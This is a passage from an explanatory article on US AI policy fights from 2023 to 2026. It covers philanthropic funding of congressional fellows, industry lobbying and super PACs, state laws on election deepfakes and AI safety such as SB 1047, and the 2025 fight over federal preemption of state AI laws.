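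Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy, but tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show some of its funding. The grants listed for 2022 to 2024 total about $30 million. The largest was $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. More than half of the total came through donor-advised funds, which don't have to name the original donor. Horizon may well have run its program independently, but it still relied heavily on the couple who had paid for its launch.

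Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defended its focus on catastrophe. He wrote that data on such events is "inherently limited because they haven’t happened yet", and that people had called its pandemic work speculative before COVID. This is a fair answer to critics who wanted more evidence, though it doesn't address whether other problems were losing attention. Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, said Washington could work on both catastrophic risks and other problems. He called the accusation of deliberate distraction "full of it".

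Some effective altruists thought the reporting was slanted. On their online forum, a commenter on a later Politico story, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, wrote that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as "business as usual but philanthropy as weird and possibly nefarious". The October article does quote Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist, saying "It’s all kind of hidden". *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) retold the article in Fortune as a story about "covertly wielding influence".

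The fellows' funding was public, however. Open Philanthropy's grant page (2022) gives the sum, $2,869,940, and names 15 fellows with their hosts, including Heinrich's office. Bordelon took many of the placements from Horizon's website. He had better grounds for suspicion in Alstott's attempt to keep his licensing plan private and Levine's refusal to say how much the foundation had since spent on fellows.

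### Whether the fellows changed a bill or a rule

There is no public evidence that a Horizon fellow changed a federal AI law, and Congress had passed no major new AI law by the end of 2023. Blumenthal's licensing plan never passed, and his office would not say whether its fellow had worked on it. Young's office said its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had "limited involvement" in AI policy. Senators have an obvious reason to play down a fellow's role, but independent reporting supports the account from Young's office. Axios' *Republican AI staffers to watch* (2023), published three months before the controversy, named two permanent aides as the leaders of his AI work.

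A later case suggests, but does not prove, that a Horizon fellow influenced legislation. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Many effective altruists favor chip controls, but so do national security hawks, and Banks did not need a fellow to persuade him to be tough on China.

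The evidence is much stronger for Biden's executive order, but it concerns RAND, not the fellows. In mid-December 2023 Bordelon reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting duty for powerful models. Senator Ted Cruz cited that story in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony the month before. Cruz was attacking the order as a plan for censorship, and a RAND spokesperson described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. But Matheny had told a RAND meeting that RAND's analyses "informed" the coming order.

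An organization that received Open Philanthropy money very probably helped write a federal rule. The rule was milder than the licensing Alstott had proposed, and Trump revoked it 15 months later.

Whether the money changed anyone's mind is less clear. Ben Buchanan, who came to the Biden White House from CSET and helped design the administration's chip controls, told the Washington Examiner (2026) that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Donors often fund people who already agree with them, which still gives the donors' preferences more weight in Washington, even if nobody takes instructions from them.

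### The money on the other side

Corporate lobbyists already far outnumbered the safety movement's when Bordelon was describing the movement's dominance. According to *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, organizations hired lobbyists to work on AI 3,410 times in 2023, up from 1,552 in 2022, with some people counted more than once. Public Citizen's *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations* found that corporations and allied trade groups hired 85% of the lobbyists. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reported that two safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, registered their first lobbyists only in late 2023 and each spent close to $100,000 that quarter. The Center for AI Policy had run out of money and closed by June 2025.

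Philanthropists had paid for staff inside congressional offices and for the think tanks those offices consulted, which can influence policy more than a lobbyist's visit. But by 2024 their opponents were gaining influence. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that strict safety rules would let China overtake America in AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. Representative Ted Lieu, once "freaked out" by the most advanced models, now wanted to know the specific threat before he would legislate.

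Influence is as hard to prove here as it was with the fellows. Lieu had already been noncommittal when Javorsky approached him in November 2023. The industry also had the easier task, because it mostly needed Congress to do nothing. Lawmakers and lobbyists judged its campaign a success because no AI regulation was moving, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

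Spending on AI lobbying then rose sharply, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying that year and Google spent $16.5 million, though those totals cover lobbying on every subject. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million.

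OpenAI and Anthropic were both expanding quickly in Washington, but they wanted different policies. OpenAI, despite Altman's earlier call for licensing, was now trying to avoid broad regulation, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic supported chip controls and publicly opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and by June 2025 the White House was reportedly annoyed with the company, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Anthropic hired three outside lobbying firms in late 2025 and three more in early 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $490,000 on outside firms and OpenAI spent $330,000, according to an article republished by Mehlman Consulting, a lobbying firm.

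The largest sums went into elections. Leading the Future, formed in August 2025 to oppose strict AI rules, is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It has taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity, according to a CNBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. An allied group, Build American AI, began a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy. By February 2026, Leading the Future claimed $125 million, and super PACs funded by Meta and Anthropic were planning to spend at least $65 million, according to Sludge (2026), a news site that investigates money in politics.

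Leading the Future's $125 million is more than 40 times what Open Philanthropy set aside for its first fellows, but much closer to the $97 million the foundation gave CSET. The safety movement's backers also had substantial money, but they mostly paid for research and staff, while the accelerationists' backers put their money into elections.

### How closely Politico looked at each side

Politico also covered the AI industry's spending on influence. In November 2023, Bordelon and Hailey Fuchs wrote about the AI boom among lobbyists. Bordelon's December story on company-funded fellows was as detailed as his October investigation. In 2025, Politico reported on OpenAI's and Anthropic's growing operations in Washington.

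Politico covered accelerationists as a movement in less depth. In its October 2023 story, it traced Open Philanthropy's grants, board seats and investments, and reported that the group's former chief executive had once shared a home with Anthropic's. Its culture-clash story gave accelerationists a few lines near the end. They named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen but did not mention his spending. This was partly because accelerationists had little organization in Washington to investigate in 2023. Companies must also disclose their lobbying every quarter, which leaves reporters less to uncover.

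Sludge has since published closer counterparts to the October investigation. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) used travel disclosures to identify a nonprofit that paid for senior aides to tour AI companies and whose members included lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) found that another industry nonprofit had flown a dozen aides to Austin to meet companies lobbying against state AI rules.

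In late 2026 each camp has lobbyists, super PACs and the support of at least one leading AI company, but the opponents of strict rules have more corporate money. Neither camp has the federal law it wants, since Congress has not put binding safety rules on the most powerful models or overridden the states' AI laws.

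## State AI laws and the 2025 fight to override them

State legislatures began writing AI rules while Congress was still debating them. In 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried to override the state rules through the budget bill, then the annual defense bill, and finally an executive order. Two of the three public issues of Morning Tech cover the conflict, one from its early days and one from three weeks before Trump signed the order.

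### Election deepfakes in the issue of 7 February 2024

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received robocalls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote. Steve Kramer, a veteran Democratic operative, admitted he was behind the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI in politics, according to The Hill.

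Culhane opened the 7 February Morning Tech with the states' response to the calls. Lawmakers had since proposed 21 bills on the use of AI in campaign messages, bringing the year's total to 39 bills in 27 states. At least 15 legislatures were holding hearings that month, and the Indiana House had already passed one bill unanimously. Lawmakers were in a hurry because some sessions last only a few months, and hardly anyone expected Congress to pass a major AI law that year.

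Many of the bills required only disclosure, so a campaign could publish AI-made material as long as it said so. Others would ban deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) under certain conditions. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Culhane that disclosure was not enough because it did nothing about the false content. He compared it to letting a bank warn customers that it might defraud them, when somebody should be policing the fraud. The comparison is a little unfair, since a label tells viewers that a particular video is fake. But labels work only if the maker adds them, and someone trying to trick voters into staying home would not do that.

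West preferred a law that Minnesota had passed in 2023. It bans making or publishing a deepfake of someone without their consent within 90 days of an election, if the aim is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A New York bill would impose a similar ban for 60 days before an election, and an Arizona bill for 90. These time limits leave more room for political speech during the rest of the year, but they also mean the bans don't cover earlier deepfakes.

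The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had proposed making robocalls with cloned voices illegal. Senators Ben Ray Luján and Mark Kelly urged it to adopt the ban in the letter they gave Morning Tech, and the agency soon did, according to Sumability's *As Deepfakes Target Voters, States and DC Move to Restrict AI-Generated Political*. Culhane pointed out that the ban covered only a small part of the problem.

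Congress did less. A bipartisan Senate bill would have banned deepfakes of federal candidates, but Ilana Beller of Public Citizen told Culhane that state and local candidates would probably be targets too. In March 2024, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski introduced a disclosure bill, and two House members introduced another, according to Inside Political Law's *As States Lead Efforts to Address Deepfakes in Political Ads* (2024). None of these bills became law.

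Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* compared the laws of eighteen states and found few cases of anyone using them during the 2024 campaign. Harmful deepfakes may have been rare, or few people may have tried to enforce the laws.

Some of the laws also faced court challenges. A Minnesota state representative who had posted deepfakes of Kamala Harris sued to overturn the law West admired, arguing that it violated the right to political speech. A federal judge blocked a California law soon after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* counted 29 states with laws on political deepfakes in 2026 and reported that courts had overturned California's and Hawaii's.

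The February issue gave other examples of slow progress in Washington. Senators Hickenlooper and Mike Braun asked the Labor Department about its progress on the tasks in Biden's AI order, which included helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Senator Josh Hawley tried to get a quick vote on a bill that would let victims of online child sexual exploitation sue the platforms that hosted the abuse material, but Senator Ron Wyden blocked it because he thought the bill would weaken encryption.

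### Amazon's warning about a patchwork

The issue also covered a post that David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of public policy, had published that morning. Zapolsky noted that state lawmakers had introduced hundreds of AI bills that year and urged Congress to act to "avoid a patchwork of state regulations". In the lead story, Beller had also said a federal law would be better because the rules would be consistent, but wanted states to legislate in the meantime. Amazon wanted Congress to act before the states did.

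Morning Tech compared Amazon's position with an earlier fight over privacy. After California passed the first state privacy law in 2018, technology companies lobbied Congress for a milder federal law that would override it. They failed, and adapted to a growing set of state privacy laws, some of which they helped shape. The newsletter predicted that lobbying for a federal AI law might also increase if states started passing new AI laws. It named California and Connecticut as the states to watch.

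### Connecticut, Colorado and SB 1047

On Politico's podcast, in *Connecticut is looking to be a first mover on AI regulation*, Morning Tech writer Culhane interviewed state senator James Maroney, the sponsor of Connecticut's S.B. 2, who had earlier helped pass the state's privacy law. Maroney wanted to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, housing and lending. The bill died in May 2024 after Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat, threatened to veto it, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. Fear of hobbling businesses was one of his main reasons, Fortune (2024) reported. A year later, Lamont was cautious about another Maroney bill and worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations", Pluribus News reported. Amazon made the same argument in almost the same words.

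That month, Colorado passed a law modeled on Maroney's bill. The law required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination by their AI systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked for changes before it was due to take effect in February 2026, and the legislature later postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. No Morning Tech coverage of the Colorado law is public.

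California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, such as a biological attack. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power for training and created a state oversight board.

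Legislators softened the bill before passing it. Developers would have to show "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which then told Newsom that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden".

No Morning Tech item on SB 1047 is public, but other Politico reporting covered both sides. The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, some AI pioneers, and the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored it, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Meta, OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway fought it. So did Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, Bay Area Democrats in Congress.

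Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). OpenAI preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, according to Brice's *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill that the tech industry called* (2024). Start-up founders feared the bill could send them to prison, a claim Wiener called "completely and utterly untrue" in Playbook's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). He said the bill affected only the largest models. The same article reported that 77% of likely voters supported the bill in a poll conducted for its sponsor.

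Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing used to train them, so it would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model even when people used it for basic tasks. Both were arguments for a different law. Newsom did not endorse OpenAI's case for leaving the matter to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

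Politico gave more political explanations for the veto, including California's dependence on taxes from the technology industry and the donors Newsom might need if he ran for president. His stated reasons don't rule out either motive, but neither is proven.

In *What Gavin Newsom just did to the global AI debate*, published in Digital Future Daily, Robertson (2024) called the veto of SB 1047 a setback for AI safety advocates and expected California's next bill to address more immediate uses of AI. Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53, was closer to SB 1047 than Robertson expected. Newsom signed it in September 2025, making California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described SB 53 as weaker than SB 1047.

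### The moratorium of 2025

Morning Tech's forecast was half right. After states passed AI laws, the industry and its allies did push Congress harder, but their main proposal in 2025 was to stop states from enforcing those laws, with no federal rules to replace them.

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, according to *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill*. One provision would have barred states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, with a narrow exception for criminal laws.

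Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from such a bill if they are mainly about something other than the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money. His first version required states to observe the moratorium to stay eligible for further grants from a federal broadband program, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. After the Senate parliamentarian asked for a rewrite, Cruz attached the condition to a new $500 million fund, StateScoop reported.

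Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that a loophole still put the broadband program's full $42 billion at risk, according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). States might have to choose between consumer protection and rural internet access. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported that advocacy groups quickly spread this warning.

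Many of the opponents were Republicans, including 17 governors and Senators Marsha Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. According to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*, 260 state lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats, signed a separate letter.

Blackburn, from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against using AI to copy artists' voices. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But a law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in EPIC (2025) that a law protecting people from AI will often burden AI, so states might be unable to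 enforce the laws Blackburn wanted to exempt.

The deal lasted about a day. Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump, took over the first hour of Steve Bannon's program *War Room* to attack it, according to The Verge. On 30 June Blackburn withdrew her support, and early the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

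Supporters of preemption reasonably objected to the influence of states with large markets. In *Blackburn-Cruz ‘AI Moratorium’ compromise is a win for tech consumers*, Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center argued that companies selling nationwide would follow California's rules everywhere, which would let one state decide for the rest. In a letter published by the R Street Institute, a coalition asked for temporary preemption while Congress wrote national rules, and warned that conflicting state laws threatened security and competitiveness. Both groups cited the number of state bills, about 1,000 by the Consumer Choice Center's count, but this is a poor measure of how many rules a company must follow because most bills never become law.

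The best argument against the moratorium was that Congress had nothing ready to replace the laws it would suspend. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, said any limit on state laws should come with enforceable federal protections. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough" to protect consumers from large technology companies (Tennessee Attorney General, *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment*, 2025). After years of failed federal privacy and AI bills, opponents had good reason to doubt that a pause would lead to a national law.

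### The preemption stories of 20 November 2025

Republicans tried again in November. In Morning Tech on the 20th, Miller told readers that the issue was "packed with developments" on preemption. Brendan Bordelon and Christine Mui had obtained a draft executive order that Trump might sign as soon as the next day. It would give federal agencies these jobs:

- The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws.
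- The Commerce Department would publish a review of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would examine whether state requirements violated the federal law it enforces.
- The FCC would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state laws.

The draft order would also restrict broadband funds for states with strict AI rules, much as Cruz had tried to do. A White House official told Politico that any discussion of an order was speculation until an official announcement.

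Trump was also asking Congress to put preemption in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. He told the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum that letting every state approve AI would stop America from doing what it had to do to beat China. Marc Andreessen and the head of the Consumer Technology Association quickly supported the idea.

Benjamin Guggenheim explained in the same issue why it would be difficult. Negotiators needed agreement from the leaders of both parties on the Armed Services committees, and probably from the commerce committees too. Democrats did not want to override state laws without federal rules in place. Guggenheim's anonymous sources had doubts, which proved correct. One person familiar with the talks said it was "hard to see this coming together".

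In the letter, more than 250 groups, including the AI Now Institute and unions representing Google and healthcare workers, urged congressional leaders to keep preemption out of the defense bill. They also asked for federal protections and for states to be free to go further. Two other groups wrote to House Majority Leader Steve Scalise asking to see the text of the proposal, a request Miller reported in one sentence near the end. Congress was considering a major change to state powers in a bill it had to pass soon, and the public could not read the wording.

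### The December order and its effects

Congress left preemption out of the defense bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the executive order, which closely followed the draft. The order created the litigation task force, ordered the Commerce Department's review and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force could argue that state laws interfered with interstate commerce or conflicted with existing federal law, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026).

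An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and financial pressure. Colorado was an early target. Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that a court blocked it three days later. On 14 May 2026, before any court had decided whether the law was valid, Polis signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis had wanted changes since 2024.

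Other states kept legislating. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law on 29 May 2026, two years after Governor Lamont's veto threat killed the first bill, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026).

As of late 2026, Congress has not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The FTC has proposed a policy statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC disputes that claim. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027.
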